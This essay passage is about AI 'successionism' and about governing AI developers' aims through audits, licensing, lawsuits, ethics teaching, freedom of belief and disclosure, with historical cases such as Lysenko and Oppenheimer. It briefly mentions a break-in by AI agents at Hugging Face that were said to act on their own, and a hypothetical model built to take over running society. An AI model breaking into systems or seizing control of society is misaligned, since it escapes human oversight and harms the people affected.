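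In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They agreed only to "aim" to have independent directors review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It is too early to judge the results, but METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in suggests that outsiders can find out a good deal about a particular failure when a company cooperates.

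Such audits would miss successionism almost entirely. An auditor can test whether a model hacks into other systems or follows its developer's instructions, but an auditor checking alignment takes the developer's aims as given. If a developer wanted a model to take over running society and built one that did exactly as intended, the auditor could truthfully report that every control had worked.

Some outside bodies do judge the aims of research. Since 1990 British law has required a licence for each research project on human embryos. The regulator may grant one only for purposes that Parliament has approved, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. Parliament also forbade research on embryos more than fourteen days old. British scientists have done important work under these rules. But embryo research is easier to divide by purpose than AI, because the same language model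 can be used to draft letters or to govern a country. A licensing body for AI would have to look at what a company allowed its systems to decide, as well as why it trained them.

Lawsuits have so far revealed more about AI founders' aims than audits have. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but it made public the emails in which he and Altman planned the company. Duball also mentions a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs reject the defence that the agents acted on their own. But people can sue only after the event, and they must show that they suffered a harm a court will recognise.

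### Teaching the history

A field can teach ethics to its future leaders while they are students, but most courses on data science, statistics and AI leave it out. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (Yacoby, 2026) describes a machine-learning course at Wellesley College that paired each technical topic with an argument about its use. Yacoby wanted to reach the moral questions behind faulty data and biased methods, such as whether courts should use an algorithm at all when deciding whom to jail before trial. Near the end of the course, students learned how eugenics had influenced statistics. He warned them against appeals to objectivity by quoting Pearson and Moul, who had invoked "the cold light of statistical inquiry" against Jewish immigrants.

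The class then examined maximum likelihood, which Fisher named and developed. The method chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable. When measurement errors follow a bell curve, this means minimizing the average squared error. Suppose a hospital predicts the same recovery time for every patient. If 90 patients take 10 days and 10 take 20, the best single prediction is the average, 11 days, which is wrong by one day for the majority and nine for the minority. Yacoby's students added a hidden variable to the model, in effect allowing for two kinds of patient, and worked out whether this solved the problem.

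This is a good example of how an assumption can hurt a minority, but it is poor evidence that the mathematics carries eugenic ideals. The method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 for calculating the orbits of comets, favours the majority in the same way.

Twelve of the sixteen students answered an anonymous survey in class. Eleven said they enjoyed the ethical content, and nine said it improved their understanding of the mathematics. All twelve felt better prepared to take part in public discussion of AI. One, who had always thought of statistics as neutral, wrote that learning about the influence of eugenics was "both surprising and unsettling".

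The survey did not ask about the eugenics lesson, so nobody knows how the other students took it. They had chosen the course and were told on the survey form that their answers would inform a paper about it, which may have made those answers more favourable. Even if they had been a random sample, 11 out of 12 would be compatible with a true figure between about 62 and almost 100 per cent. Yacoby acknowledges that he had no comparison group and did not follow the students afterwards, and he hopes to run a longer study. His results show that a technical course can include this history without putting students off, but not whether it changes what they do ten years later, when one of them may be running a laboratory.

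### The case against policing beliefs

All of these measures can go wrong if they become a test of opinion. International human rights law allows governments to limit how people act on their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. Successionists break no law by hoping that machines will surpass us. They may also be partly right, for instance about the moral claims of conscious machines, and the field would take longer to learn this if it silenced them.

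Ideological vetting damaged Soviet biology for decades. In 1948 the Soviet authorities made the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity official doctrine and suppressed Mendelian genetics, which his supporters associated with eugenics and fascism. Geneticists lost their posts and laboratories. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison in 1943. Some founders of genetics really had been eugenicists, but that did not make Mendel's laws false.

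A milder case involved Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954, a few months before he promised electricity too cheap to meter, the commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist associations and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. The commission thus lost a critic whose advice it needed. The US government annulled the decision in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death.

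People in power usually write the tests of acceptable belief. If British universities had examined geneticists' beliefs in the 1920s, when eugenics was respectable, they would have been more likely to exclude Penrose than Fisher. Unpopular visions have also accompanied good science. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation and Sutton's reinforcement learning methods work just as well for people who find the two men's hopes repellent. Successionists who feared for their jobs would probably keep quiet at work without changing their minds. Samuel could attend the symposium on worthy successors only by agreeing not to name most of the people there, but Sutton argues in public, so Patel could challenge him publicly.

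These are strong reasons to leave researchers' opinions alone, but they apply less to the people who control a company. A board can ask a prospective chief executive whether he accepts the company's stated purpose without persecuting him, because his answer bears on what he would do with other people's money and, in this case, possibly with their future. A hospital could reasonably ask the same of a director who had publicly said that some patients were not worth treating.

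Disclosure looks like a way to get this information without punishing anyone. AI companies could state whether they intend their systems ever to govern people, what they would never hand over, and who could change that policy. The statement would cover the company's plans, so employees could keep their beliefs private, and critics would have something definite to hold the company to. But stated aims can be vague or insincere, and they can change. Musk, for example, once dreaded the role of "biological bootloader" and later described how it might succeed.

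Disclosure can also make biased advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, raising their recommendations by about a fifth, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A leader who has openly declared his hopes for machines may likewise feel freer to act on them.

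Galton stated his aims openly, even in his will, and the university still took his money. In 1931 Major Church admitted to the Commons that voluntary sterilisation was a first step towards compulsion, and his candour made a difference because MPs could vote against his bill. Shareholders who disliked an AI leader's aims might be able to vote against a director, but most of the people those aims would affect own no shares.
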